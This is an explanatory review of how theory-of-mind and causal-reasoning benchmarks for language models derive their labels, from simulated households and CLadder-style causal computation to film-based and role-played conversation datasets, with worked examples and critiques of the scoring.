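People usually quote the figures in the first column, which are easy to misread. They are each model's scores on its hardest group of stories, after a search for stories that the model would fail. GPT-4o scored 77% on its easiest group. Llama's 0% cannot be a plain share of correct answers, because the paper's breakdown by question type gives it at least 31% on some questions from the same group. A search like this can prove that failures exist, but it does not measure how often a model would fail on unselected stories.

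The search found stories that were hard for other models as well as the one guiding it. GPT-4o scored 61% on stories selected to be hard for it and 68% on those selected to be hard for Llama. Compared with generating many stories and keeping the hardest, the search lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, although it also produced shorter stories.

The last two columns are more informative about inference. For some questions, such as where Anne is now, every character in the story would give the same answer, so a model only needs to track events. The three models did worse on these questions than on those where the characters' beliefs differ. Sclar and colleagues conclude that poor state tracking accounts for part of the difficulty. The figures fit this conclusion, but they come from stories chosen because models failed them, and the search may have favoured plots that are hard to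 follow.

The researchers then trained a small Llama model on 79,700 questions and answers from the generator. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, but only from 75% to 81% on BigToM, whose stories have a different form. The model may have become better at reasoning about beliefs, or it may have learned the conventions that ToMi, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM share. Either way, a high score on a generated benchmark is harder to interpret if the model was trained on a similar generator's output, even if it has never seen the benchmark's own stories.

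The search produced 1,620 stories for each model, 90 in each of the 18 groups, and Sclar and colleagues have put a large sample of the generator's output online. Anyone can generate more stories or rerun the search against a newer model. Adding new kinds of event takes more work, because someone has to write and test the belief updates for each one. The stories also give their characters little motive. In one, Amelia moves a first-aid kit from a storage bin to a cabinet in another room for no stated reason.

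### Simulated households

MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM both use VirtualHome, a program that simulates people doing everyday tasks in furnished apartments and can render the scenes as video. The simulated characters act because they want something.

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a program to choose an apartment, an object for the character to look for and a starting state. The program represents the character's beliefs as the probability that each object is in each place. She can see everything in the room she is in except what is inside closed containers. A planner chooses her actions based on her goal and beliefs, so she may walk to a cabinet, find it empty, and try the fridge. The program records the true state, her goal and her beliefs at every step. The tested model receives a video, a text description of the apartment and the actions, or both. Simple templates produce the text,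 and GPT-4 rewords it. The benchmark has 600 two-choice questions, half on beliefs and half on goals, about 134 videos.

In one example, the video shows Emily walking past a wine glass without picking it up. She then opens and closes a kitchen cabinet and heads for another. The text mentions a cupcake in the microwave. The question is whether she has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. The cupcake is the better answer, since she could have taken the glass.

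Emily's actions fit several goals, so the goal in the record could not simply serve as the correct answer. The benchmark instead uses what it calls an ideal observer, a program that is given what the character has seen and how the planner works. At each step, the program checks every combination of goal and belief and discards those that don't fit what she saw and did. The correct option comes from the combinations that remain, and the wrong option from those discarded. The label is the answer that the evidence favours, which need not be the goal that the program generating the story gave her. This removes much of the uncertainty in BigToM's backward questions, assuming that people choose their actions roughly as the planner does.

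*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) adds a second person. It contains 225 generated interactions in which one character tries to help the other, tries to hinder them, or pursues a separate goal. Neither knows the other's goal at the start, and each sees only part of the apartment. A planner that includes language models produces their movements and conversation. The program then divides the evidence between video and text, for example by showing the actions on video and giving the conversation as text, so that a model has to combine them. The 900 multiple-choice questions are split equally among what a character believes about the apartment, whether she is helping or hindering, and what she believes the other person wants.

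With two people, the same behaviour has more possible explanations. Suppose John asks Mary where the beer is, she suggests the coffee table, and he finds it there. Mary may have known where it was and helped him, or she may have believed it was somewhere else and tried to mislead him. The question removes this ambiguity by specifying her goal: if Mary has been trying to hinder John, where is she least likely to have believed the beer was? The answer is the coffee table. Human participants averaged 93.5% on a sample of the questions, so most of the questions are clear to people.

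These conditions make the answers defensible, but they give the model information that an observer in real life would have to infer, such as that Mary is trying to hinder John. The range of situations is also narrow. Chen and colleagues name the household settings and synthetic video as the main limitation of such benchmarks. Researchers continue to use them, and *Who Knows What* (2026) tests a new method on both benchmarks.

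### The price of a label by construction

Every label in these benchmarks follows from rules of perception and memory that the author chose, and these rules vary. In Hi-ToM, a character who enters a room sees every object in it, even those in containers. In MMToM-QA, the character has to open the containers first. In ExploreToM, if Beth leaves the kitchen, everyone who was elsewhere still believes she is in the kitchen until they learn otherwise. This is reasonable for a minute or two, but after an hour most people would say they didn't know where Beth was. Characters in these stories never forget, become unsure or guess, so a model could lose marks for answering as a sensible person would. Test-makers can reduce this risk by stating the rules, as He and colleagues did, or by using only short stories in which any reasonable rules would give the same answer.

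Having a language model rewrite a story can also make its labels wrong. Sclar and colleagues had Llama rewrite their plain stories to sound more natural, one event at a time, while a language model checked after each step that the recorded beliefs still held. A human reader had agreed with 99% of the labels on a sample of plain stories, but agreed with only 89% after the rewriting. Models also scored 12 percentage points higher on average on the rewritten stories, partly because the new prose sometimes made a character's mental state explicit. Sclar and colleagues decided to use the rewritten stories only for training and to test models on the plain ones. The plain stories have more reliable labels, but they contain unnatural sentences such as "Alexis witnessed this action in secret (and only this action)", which state the most important fact outright.

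Desires are harder to label than beliefs. If we know that Ann saw Ben put the key on the shelf, we can work out where she thinks it is, but what she has seen doesn't determine whether she wants it. A character's desire is known only if someone specified it at the start, and a tested model then has to infer it from behaviour. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, do this with simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 destinations. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of places they believe are open. The researchers chose simulation because real records of people's movements have no labels for belief or desire. Their stated assumptions include that people act on desires and beliefs of the kinds in the model, and that they take a nearly direct route to their goal. If real behaviour didn't have this structure, they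 write, the desires and beliefs to be inferred would not be well defined.

None of the six benchmarks has a rule for emotions. Sclar and colleagues limited ExploreToM to beliefs and knowledge, where they expected answers to be unambiguous across cultures. To include emotions, they would have needed rules for how people feel about events, such as "a person is annoyed when someone moves her key." Ann may well be annoyed when she sees Ben put her key on the shelf, but she may also be amused, or relieved that he hasn't lost it.

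## Computing causal answers from a hidden model

Someone writing a belief story has to decide what characters remember and whom they trust. Causal questions require fewer such decisions because a program can calculate the answers once the writer has chosen a graph and its probabilities.

The best-known benchmark of this sort is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023 and Jin describes in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*. It contains 10,112 yes/no questions on all three of Pearl's levels, according to the survey *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024).

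### How CLadder makes a question

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, describe a generator that combines ready-made parts. It makes a question in four steps:

1. The program picks a small causal graph from a fixed collection, such as a treatment and an outcome with a common cause. It also picks a probability for each variable given its direct causes. Every variable has only two values, such as "recovers" and "doesn't recover".
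2. It picks one of ten kinds of query. These range from simple correlations to the average effect of an intervention and the effect of a treatment on the people who actually received it.
3. An inference engine, which is a program that applies the rules of causal inference, finds the right formula for the query, puts in the numbers and reduces the result to "yes" or "no".
4. Templates turn the graph, the numbers and the query into English. Some versions use nonsense words, or causes and effects that defy common sense, so that a model can't rely on what it knows about the world.

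Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, reproduce an item about a married couple and an alarm clock. The text describes an imaginary world "without any unmentioned factors or causal relationships". In this world, the husband has a direct effect on his wife and on the clock, and the wife has a direct effect on the clock. If he sets the alarm, she sets it 24% of the time; if he doesn't, she sets it 74% of the time. The alarm then rings with these probabilities:

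| | Wife doesn't set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set it | 8% | 54% |
| Husband sets it | 41% | 86% |

The question is whether the husband makes the alarm more likely to ring if we disregard his effect through his wife. The engine compares his setting the alarm with his not setting it, while the wife behaves as she would if he had not:

0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) ≈ 0.32

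The result is positive, so the label is "yes". Another CLadder question about this couple is whether the husband, through his effect on his wife, makes the alarm more likely to ring. With these numbers the label is "no", because she is less likely to set the alarm when he does, and that change alone lowers the chance of ringing by 23 percentage points.

### A treatment that only looks helpful

The most familiar trap in causal questions is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Suppose that some patients take a cough syrup and we want to know whether it helps them recover within a week. Half of the patients have a mild illness and half a severe one:

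| Illness | Share of patients | Take the syrup | Recover with syrup | Recover without syrup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Severe | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Of the patients who take the syrup, 58% recover. Of those who don't, only 32% do. But the syrup lowers the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both rows of the table. The raw comparison misleads because 80% of the people who take the syrup were only mildly ill to begin with, compared with 20% of the others:

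With syrup: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

Without syrup: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

To find the effect of the syrup, we need to know what would happen if everyone took it and if nobody did. Neither policy would change how ill the patients were at the start, so both calculations should use the 50/50 mix of the whole population. This gives the adjustment formula, in which *x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* the confounder:

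*P*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ_z *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) *P*(*z*)

Everyone takes it: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

Nobody takes it: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

The effect is −0.10, so the label for "Does the syrup make recovery more likely?" is "no".

The same figures can give the opposite answer with a different graph. Suppose that taking the syrup makes the illness more likely to be mild. Severity is then part of how the syrup works, so we should not adjust for it. The effect is the raw difference, +0.26, and the label is "yes". The back-door criterion is a standard rule for when the formula is valid. The variables in *z* must block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment, and none of them may be an effect of the treatment.

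The prompt in a CLadder item normally includes the causal graph and the necessary probabilities, but not the formula, the calculation or the answer. A correct answer can therefore show that a language model derived a consequence from a causal model it was given, but not that it discovered what causes what. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, adds that these items leave out the question of whether the evidence supports any causal conclusion at all, which people constantly have to judge in practice.

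Some labels don't depend on the calculation. One kind of query concerns two causes of a common effect, neither of which influences the other. Clarke and colleagues read the generator's code and found that the label is always "no" if the question is whether one cause affects the other, and always "yes" if the question is whether it does *not*. These labels are correct, but the program produces them without using the correlation printed in the prompt or the probabilities. Clarke and colleagues also found shortcuts in other kinds of CLadder question.

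### When the visible input does not determine the answer

Suppose the text about the syrup doesn't mention severity. The reader learns only that half of the patients took the syrup, that 58% of them recovered, and that 32% of the others did. In the author's hidden model, the effect is still −0.10. But a different model, in which patients toss a coin to decide whether to take the syrup and taking it raises recovery from 32% to 58%, would produce the same figures. The correct answer is "no" in the first model and "yes" in the second, and the reader can't tell which one the author used.

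The figures do rule out some answers. Patients who took the syrup and recovered make up 29% of all patients. If everybody had taken it, between 29% and 79% would have recovered, depending on how many of the half who went without it would have recovered with it. By the same reasoning, between 16% and 66% would have recovered if nobody had taken it. The effect could be anything from −0.37 to +0.63, so the syrup could help or harm.

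The effect of the syrup is therefore not identifiable, so a question about it has no correct definite answer. The author's record contains a number for the effect, but marking a model against it would reward a lucky guess about which world the author had in mind.

Test-makers can use an algorithm to find such items among questions about the effects of interventions. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) points to one by Ilya Shpitser and Pearl. Given a graph, it either finds a formula for the effect in terms of observable quantities or shows that none exists. Counterfactual questions need a separate check, because a graph that determines the average effect of a treatment may not determine its effect on the people who took it.

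CLadder avoids the problem by including only identifiable queries. Two other benchmarks, Corr2Cause and CausalDS, make it part of the test.

### Corr2Cause: does the claim follow?

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents Corr2Cause, a benchmark that hides the causal graph from the tested model. Each item lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then gives a causal claim. The label is 1 if the claim follows from the list and 0 otherwise.

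Suppose that *A*, *B* and *C* all correlate with one another, but that *A* and *C* are independent given *B*. In other words, once we know *B*, learning *A* tells us nothing more about *C*. Three graphs fit this description:

- *A* → *B* → *C*
- *A* ← *B* ← *C*
- *A* ← *B* → *C*

The claim "*A* directly causes *B*" is true only in the first graph, so it is labeled 0. If *A* and *C* both correlate with *B* but not with each other, the only graph that fits is *A* → *B* ← *C*, so the same claim is labeled 1.

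A label of 0 means that the claim doesn't follow from the list, not that it is false. The claim is true in the first of the three graphs above, but its label is still 0. If a model answers "no" because it has inferred that *A* does not cause *B*, the answer is scored as correct, even though the list doesn't support that inference.

To produce the labels, a program generated all 6,325 distinct graphs with two to six variables and sorted them into 2,376 groups whose members imply the same correlations and independences. It then tested six claims about each pair of variables: that the first causes the second directly, that it does so only through other variables, the same two claims with the roles reversed, that the two share a cause, and that they share an effect. A claim is valid only if it holds in every graph in the group. Only 3 of the 90 items about three variables are valid, and all 3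 come from the pattern *A* → *B* ← *C*. Under 19% of all 207,972 items are valid, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 81% of the time.

These labels assume that no unlisted variable is at work, and each item begins by describing "a closed system" to rule such variables out. They also assume faithfulness, meaning that the independences reflect the structure of the graph and aren't numerical coincidences. In the alarm-clock example, the husband raises the chance of ringing directly and lowers it through his wife. With slightly different numbers, the two effects would cancel exactly, leaving his action and the ringing uncorrelated. Someone who saw only the correlations would then wrongly conclude that he had no effect. Jin and colleagues assume, as researchers in the field commonly do, that such cancellation doesn't happen.

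### CausalDS: estimate or abstain

CausalDS tests agents, meaning language models that can run code. Each agent receives a story, a table of data and a question, all based on a structural causal model whose equations and true effects it cannot see. The agent has to work out the causal graph from the story, decide whether the question has an answer, and if so estimate it from the data. In harder versions, the table contains only noisy measurements of some variables, which makes effects harder to estimate but does not change which of them are identifiable.

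A program samples the graph, and a language model then names the variables and writes the story. If the graph has no arrow between two variables but their names suggest an obvious causal link, a sensible reader will add one. A language model therefore checks the names and the story against the graph and sends them back for revision. In the first batch, 146 of 895 attempts failed because the program couldn't find suitable names. The finished stories seem to convey their graphs well, at least to other language models: 12 models reconstructed the graph perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts.

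In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigating their fields. Whether they irrigate depends on the subsidy and on how permeable the soil is, and permeability also affects erosion. The agent must say which variables an analyst must leave out of the adjustment when estimating the effect of irrigation on erosion, or answer "non_id" if the effect is not identifiable. Permeability plays the same role here as severity did in the syrup example, and nobody has measured it, so "non_id" is correct under the benchmark's assumptions.

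An economist might disagree with the label, because the subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, which makes it an instrument. If irrigation adds the same amount of erosion to every field, the subsidy is enough to work out the effect. The label is right only if the agent isn't allowed to make such an assumption. Leban and colleagues report that the most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when the graph did not support it, usually because of an instrument. Some of these answers may rely on an extra assumption that is standard in econometrics, so prompts for such items should specify which assumptions are allowed.

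Abstaining was a separate skill from answering. Models that got nearly all of the answerable questions right still abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 96% of the yes/no and abstention tasks on an exam modelled on real causal studies and 90% on a harder exam.

An agent offered "non_id" as an option can also infer that there may be no answer. Okumura tested four models without such a hint, giving them descriptions of correlations too weak to support a causal conclusion. Each model withheld judgement in at least 92% of its responses when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when it asked for practical advice about the same figures. A short request to reconsider the causal relationships restored caution in most cases. Okumura concludes that the models were capable of caution but did not show it when asked for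 advice. A high abstention score on an exam is therefore weak evidence that a model will hold back when a manager wants a recommendation.

The three benchmarks keep different things from the model:

| | Visible input | Hidden from the model | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | A graph in words and the necessary probabilities | The formula and the calculation | Yes or no |
| Corr2Cause | A list of correlations and independences | The set of graphs that fit the list | Whether the claim holds in all of those graphs |
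| CausalDS | A story and a table of data | The equations and the true effects | An estimate, a choice or an abstention |

### Graphs drawn by experts

Other test-makers take their labels from experts' graphs of real systems. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) used six published graphs on subjects such as rivers, COVID and coal gasification. The largest has 186 variables. They gave 12 models pairs of variables from each graph and asked whether one directly causes the other.

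The word "directly" makes the labels depend on how much detail the expert included in the graph. In an example from the study, exposure to a virus leads to infection, and infection leads to a positive test. Exposure is only an indirect cause of the positive test, so "Does exposure directly cause a positive test?" has the label "no". If the expert had left out infection, the graph would have had an arrow from exposure to the test, and the label would have been "yes", even though the disease itself was the same.

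Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the published graphs may reflect such choices. They had no alternative graphs of the same systems and no estimate of how far experts agree, so they could not establish that every "false positive" was causally wrong. The models they tested marked a direct link for 40% of the pairs that are linked only indirectly, 36% of the pairs whose arrow runs the other way, and 28% of the remaining pairs without an arrow. The 40% depends most on how much detail the experts chose to include. The 36% depends less on that choice because adding or removing an intermediate step doesn't reverse an arrow, though an expert can still get the direction wrong.

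Computed labels avoid this doubt because the author declares the list of variables complete. The code can still have errors. Xu and colleagues recomputed 8,365 CLadder answers with help from the benchmark's own engine, and 60 of the results did not match. But somebody can find and fix the cause of such a mismatch, whereas two experts may disagree about a river indefinitely. Expert graphs, however, describe real rivers and diseases, and a model could calculate perfectly in imaginary worlds without having any information about either. A developer who wants a model to help with medical research may therefore find it more useful to measure agreement with an expert, even a fallible one.

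### What carries over to mental states

The identifiability check also works for beliefs. Before accepting a label, a test-maker can look for a second record that would produce the same story but a different answer. If the train ticket story left out Priya's lunch, two records would fit it and give different answers. "Priya thinks it is in the folder" would then not follow by the standard of Corr2Cause, and "can't tell" would be a correct answer to a CausalDS-style question. The ideal observer in MMToM-QA already makes a similar check.

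The rules for deriving answers don't carry over so easily from causes to mental states. In causal inference, a derivation is a sequence of steps that a program can check against the graph, as *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) sets out. Anyone who accepts the graph and the figures in the syrup example has to accept −0.10. No comparable calculation determines whether Charlotte believes Hannah about the carrot. Hi-ToM relies on an invented rule that a listener trusts whoever left the room later. Another benchmark might have characters trust their friends, and psychology offers few rules that could settle which is right, because how people tend to react doesn't determine what one particular character believes.

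A test-maker can treat a mind as a causal model, as Gandhi and colleagues did when they linked what a character perceives to what she believes and does. The rules of causal inference then apply, but the test-maker still has to supply the probabilities. Suppose Priya walks past a glass door while Tom is moving the ticket into the drawer. Her belief depends on how likely she is to have looked in, which nobody knows. If the prompt says that this probability is 30% and that she will believe whatever she sees, the chance that she thinks the ticket is in the drawer is 30%. That label is secure only because the prompt gives a number that the model would otherwise have to estimate by judging Priya's behaviour.

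## Labelling films, conversations and real people

Films, conversations and interviews have no record of what anybody believes. Test-makers can get labels from readers and viewers, who interpret what somebody says and does, or from the people who had the thoughts. Readers and viewers have much the same evidence as the tested model and can misread it. People who report their own thoughts have better information, but nobody else can infer a thought that never affected what the person said or did.

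### Beliefs in feature films

Short template stories leave out much of what makes people hard to understand, such as mixed motives, shared history and facial expressions. Several recent benchmarks therefore use film and video. *MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) has more than 2,300 multiple-choice questions about short films. *R3-VQA* (2025) covers the beliefs, intentions, desires and emotions of people in videos, and chains of social cause and effect. *MovieGraph-ToM* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) has about 65,600 questions on full-length films.

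The hidden ground truth in MovieGraph-ToM is a graph for each film, whose nodes are characters, objects, places and events. Some links run from a character to an event and record a mental state, for instance that a guard believes there has been a break-in. Others run from one event to another that it caused. Each link comes with the piece of script or the image that supports it. Wei and colleagues built the graphs in four steps:

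1. They took still frames, screenplays and lists of characters and scenes for films in MovieNet, a research collection, and used the subtitles to match each part of a script to the right frames.
2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went through the matched scripts and frames and proposed nodes and links.
3. At least two other language models judged each proposed link, which entered the graph if they agreed on it.
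4. If they disagreed, a human expert or a model trained on experts' annotations made the decision.

| | Proposed | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental states | 103,232 | 48,406 | 46.9% |
| Plot points | 2,823 | 1,614 | 57.2% |
| Causal links | 8,936 | 2,282 | 25.5% |

The checks removed more than half of the proposed mental states and three quarters of the proposed causal links. But the auditors could only judge what Gemini had proposed. If Gemini didn't propose that the guard suspects the owner, the graph doesn't contain that suspicion and no question tests it. Links that the auditing models agreed on also needed no human check, and Wei and colleagues don't report how many decisions a person made.

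The guard is fictional, so nobody can ask him what he believed. His belief is whatever the film establishes, and film-makers often leave a character's motives open on purpose. Agreement among several models shows that language models readily produce an interpretation, but the film may still allow others. The label is therefore an interpretation, and its authority depends on how many careful viewers would share it.

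Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The text reports 30 films, but the average of 2,647 proposed mental states per film implies 39, as do the averages for plot points and causal links. The shares of the three question formats add up to 106%. Their counts add up to about 65,500, but the percentages match a total of about 61,600. The figures may come from different versions of the dataset. These inconsistencies make it unclear which films and questions the results describe, though they don't make any particular label wrong.

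### Question trees and two rounds of testing

Wei and colleagues arranged the questions in trees. The root question is about a long causal chain or an important mental state, and each possible answer, right or wrong, leads to its own follow-up. For example, the root question might be why the guard drew his gun. If the model answers that he believed there was an intruder, the follow-up might be what made him believe it. If it answers that he wanted to frighten a guest, the follow-up might be what he hoped to get from the guest.

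In the first round, the model's own answers determine its path through the tree. In the second, the tester goes back to every branch the model skipped and asks the model to assume the answer that leads there. For example, the tester might ask, "Supposing the guard did want to frighten the guest, what was he trying to achieve?" Wei and colleagues use the first round to measure a model's unguided reasoning and the second to measure whether it can reason from a premise it did not choose.

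The second round needs labels that the graph cannot easily supply. The graph records what happens in the film, and in the film the guard was not trying to frighten anybody. Unlike a structural causal model, it has no equations for computing what would have happened otherwise, so the correct answer to such a follow-up must depend partly on what the question writer found plausible. All ten models scored well in this round, from 0.83 to 0.92 out of 1. Wei and colleagues see this as a sign of logical ability separate from memorised facts. It may also mean that the follow-ups have fairly obvious answers once the premise is given. Both rounds run in one continuous session, so by the second round a model has already seen part of the tree.

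Few of the questions resemble the Sally-Anne task, and only 1.8% are categorised as belief reasoning. Predicting behaviour accounts for 22.8%, inferring emotions from context for 19.3%, and recognising intentions for 15.8%. A high overall score is therefore mainly evidence of how well a model interprets behaviour and emotions in film scenes.

### Scores in three formats

The ten models all date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, at 92.0%, and LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, had the lowest. Results for four of them show how much the scores depended on the format of the question:

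| Model | Overall | Single-choice | Multiple-choice | Open-ended (average score out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.0% | 96.4% | 70.8% | 0.674 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.8% | 93.1% | 66.9% | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.1% | 93.8% | 35.4% | 0.664 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 75.1% | 84.6% | 26.9% | 0.622 |

Wei and colleagues call the drop between the two choice formats a "multiple-choice pitfall" and attribute it to well-made wrong options, but the article doesn't define either format. Chinese exams commonly use "single-choice" for questions with one correct option and "multiple-choice" for questions with several. If the benchmark follows that usage, a model has to select every correct option and no others, which is harder even without well-made wrong options. A model that judges each of four options correctly 92% of the time, independently, will get all four right only about 72% of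 the time, which is close to Gemini's 70.8%.

However, Wei and colleagues describe LLaVA's 26.9% as near chance, which fits questions with four options and one correct answer. If several options were correct, chance would be much lower, and 26.9% would be a modest achievement. It is unclear from the article which format was used, so the drop cannot yet count as evidence that the models are easily misled.

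The scores also suggest that the models answered only a small part of the dataset. For nine of the ten models, the multiple-choice score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 130, although the dataset has about 10,400 questions in this format. If they answered 130 questions, Gemini's lead over GPT-4.1 would be five answers. Sampling error could easily explain the order of the leading models, but the drop from single-choice to multiple-choice scores is much too large for that.

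For open-ended questions, a language model judged each answer, and its verdict made up 70% of the score. The other 30% measured how far the answer's wording overlapped with the reference answer. An answer needed 0.7 to count as correct, and no model averaged that high. A perfect answer that shares no words with the reference scores exactly 0.7, and an answer with an overlap of 0.2 out of 1 passes only if the judge awards it at least 0.91. Models that understood a scene and described it in their own words could therefore have fallen short, so an average just below the threshold is weak evidence for Wei and colleagues' conclusion that models can select right answers that they cannot explain.

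### Does withholding the graph force inference?

According to Wei and colleagues, hiding the graph from the model "forces genuine inference over superficial pattern matching". They also removed the mental-state labels and causal annotations from the material the model receives. But a model could still reach the answer without making the inference, or with much of the inference already done for it.

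Reviews, plot summaries and screenplays are widely available, so a model may have learned from them in training why a character lied, before it is shown any of the film. A screenplay can also describe a mental state directly in a stage direction, such as "she doesn't believe him", and removing the benchmark's own annotations does not remove that sentence. Wei and colleagues describe the text that models receive as "script dialogue" in one place and as the relevant script segment in another, so it isn't clear whether that text includes stage directions.

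The model receives the relevant part of the script and up to five important frames, already selected by a person or program, so it also doesn't have to search the film for evidence. Yet the benchmark is supposed to test understanding over the length of a film. Suppose the guard's suspicion depends on a remark he overheard an hour earlier. If the selection includes the remark, the test-maker has already found it and connected it with the later scene. If the selection leaves it out, the input doesn't determine the answer, and a model that remembers the film has an advantage over one that reasons well from the scene.

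Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the graphs and also scored highest of the ten models tested. It may be the best of the ten, but it also had an advantage. When a scene allows two interpretations, the graph is more likely to contain the one Gemini would give, and Gemini then scores a point for giving it again. The auditors reduce this advantage only when they reject Gemini's interpretation. One could test how much this affects the results by having another model propose a second set of graphs and checking whether the ranking changes.

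### Lists of beliefs for short stories

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) ran a test of that kind on a benchmark whose labels also come from a language model. They compiled 22,343 statements about 895 stories from ToMBench, each with seven labels. The labels include whether the statement is true, who has access to the information, and whether the story states or implies it. About a third of the statements are facts about the story's world, such as where a ball is. The others describe what a character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs, intentions and emotions.

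Having a model list each character's beliefs is meant to reveal mistakes behind correct answers. In one example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box but wrongly list, as one of Bob's beliefs, that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he should assume that Alice also thinks the ball is in the box. A benchmark with only the question of where Bob will look would give this model full marks.

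In the first part of the test, a model reads a story and writes its own list of statements. GPT-5 then matches this list with the reference list. The score, called F1, combines the share of the model's statements that have a match in the reference list and the share of the reference statements that the model found. In the second part, the model receives the reference statements and has to label them.

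Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and labels. The researchers chose it after comparing several models with human annotators on 21 other stories. Two experts independently wrote lists for these stories, then agreed on a joint version. Claude's lists scored 72.9 out of 100 against the joint version, the highest score of any model. Developing the method took about 1,100 hours of human work, but nobody separately audited the finished set of 895 stories.

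F1 is the same whichever of the two lists serves as the reference, so the experts' joint lists would also have scored 72.9 against Claude's. If the 21 stories are typical, careful people would score about the same on the main set, and the models' scores there should be compared with 72.9 rather than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, scored 61.6 against Claude's lists, about 11 points lower.

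When lists by Mistral-Large, which had come second in the comparison with the experts, replaced the original reference, the scores of seven models rose by 1.6 to 7.1 points. Gemma-3 27B overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro for first place by less than half a point, and the next two models also swapped places. The rest of the order stayed the same. A large difference between models on this test is therefore fairly safe to report, but a narrow lead may reflect which model wrote the reference lists.

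Each belief label records a fictional character's state as Claude understood it. Some stories determine that state, as when Bob's belief about the ball follows from what he saw, by the same conventions that a belief tracker uses. Other stories are ambiguous by design, and the researchers instructed Claude to preserve the plausible alternatives. The ambiguous stories average 47 statements each, compared with 12 for stories about persuasion. A model that settles on one sensible interpretation of an ambiguous story will miss many of the reference statements without being wrong about what the characters could be thinking.

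The reference lists also depend on what their author considers worth mentioning. In one example, Xiao Hong wants to move to a bigger office that a colleague, Xiao Li, already occupies. The list includes the fact that the two are colleagues, and a model lost credit for leaving this out, even though the omission doesn't show whether the model understood Xiao Hong.

One result depends less on these choices. Models found a story's facts much more reliably than its characters' beliefs, and the same pattern appeared in all nine models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, scored 78 on facts and 53 on characters' beliefs about the world. Some of the gap must arise because a story's facts are mostly stated in the text, while there is more freedom in deciding which beliefs to list. But the gap is also consistent with errors that Bawatneh and colleagues found by reading the models' lists, some of which credited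 a character with knowing about an event that happened in their absence.

### Thoughts written for role-played characters

*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) recorded characters' thoughts as they talked, rather than relying on readers to infer them afterwards. Two copies of the language model Llama 3 70B played the characters. Each copy received a scenario, a goal and a personality, such as "open", "disagreeable" or "neurotic", and neither could see the other's goal or personality.

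Before each utterance, the prompt required the model to complete a thought in brackets that began with words such as "I feel" or "I think that she feels". A program deleted the thought before passing the utterance to the other copy. The deleted thoughts are the hidden ground truth. For example, a question might be about what Alice felt when she said a particular line, and the correct answer is the thought that Llama wrote just before it. The three wrong options are the same character's thoughts from other points in the conversation. This keeps the options similar in style, which test-makers often fail to do when they write wrong answers by hand.

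The benchmark has about 5,400 questions on 753 conversations and covers beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. It can include emotions without a rule for how people react to events, because the label is text that already exists. Shinoda and colleagues considered collecting real conversations in which people report their own thoughts, but were concerned about cost, privacy and accuracy.

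The label describes the character's state, so a model that writes "I feel frustrated" while playing Alice has not shown that it feels anything itself. Llama wrote the thought before Alice's line, so the thought could influence what she said, which is an advantage over Gemini's interpretation of a film. But this influence is not guaranteed, because a model can write that Alice is frustrated and then give her a cheerful line that would fit relief just as well.

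The tested model sees only the conversation, which seldom determines what a character is thinking. A polite "That sounds fine" could follow from relief, resignation or a plan to back out later. The four options narrow the possibilities, and Shinoda and colleagues kept a question only if most of the human annotators and GPT-4o mini agreed that the right option was right and the wrong ones wrong. This removes many unanswerable questions and leaves a test of thoughts that an attentive outsider can recognise. It also removes questions about characters who hide their feelings well, although recognising hidden feelings is important in real life.

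Even after this selection, people who took the test chose the labelled answer only 87.3% of the time. They scored highest, at 96.9%, on what a character intended or knew. They scored 71.9% on what one character mistakenly believed about another's emotions, but each of these figures is based on only 32 questions. GPT-4o mini averaged 73.5%, and Llama 3.1 70B, the best of nine models from 2024 or earlier, averaged 77.9%. Shinoda and colleagues warn that comparing Llama models with others is unfair because a Llama model wrote the conversations and the thoughts.

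Their special set of 806 questions on false beliefs covers misunderstandings, such as when Bob thinks Alice is relieved but she is frustrated. To find these cases, human annotators and GPT-4o mini compared Alice's thought with what Bob thought about her. In an experiment on how such misunderstandings arise, human annotators found them in 51% of a sample in which the copies could not see each other's goals, personalities or thoughts. They still found them in 30.5% when the copies could see all of this.

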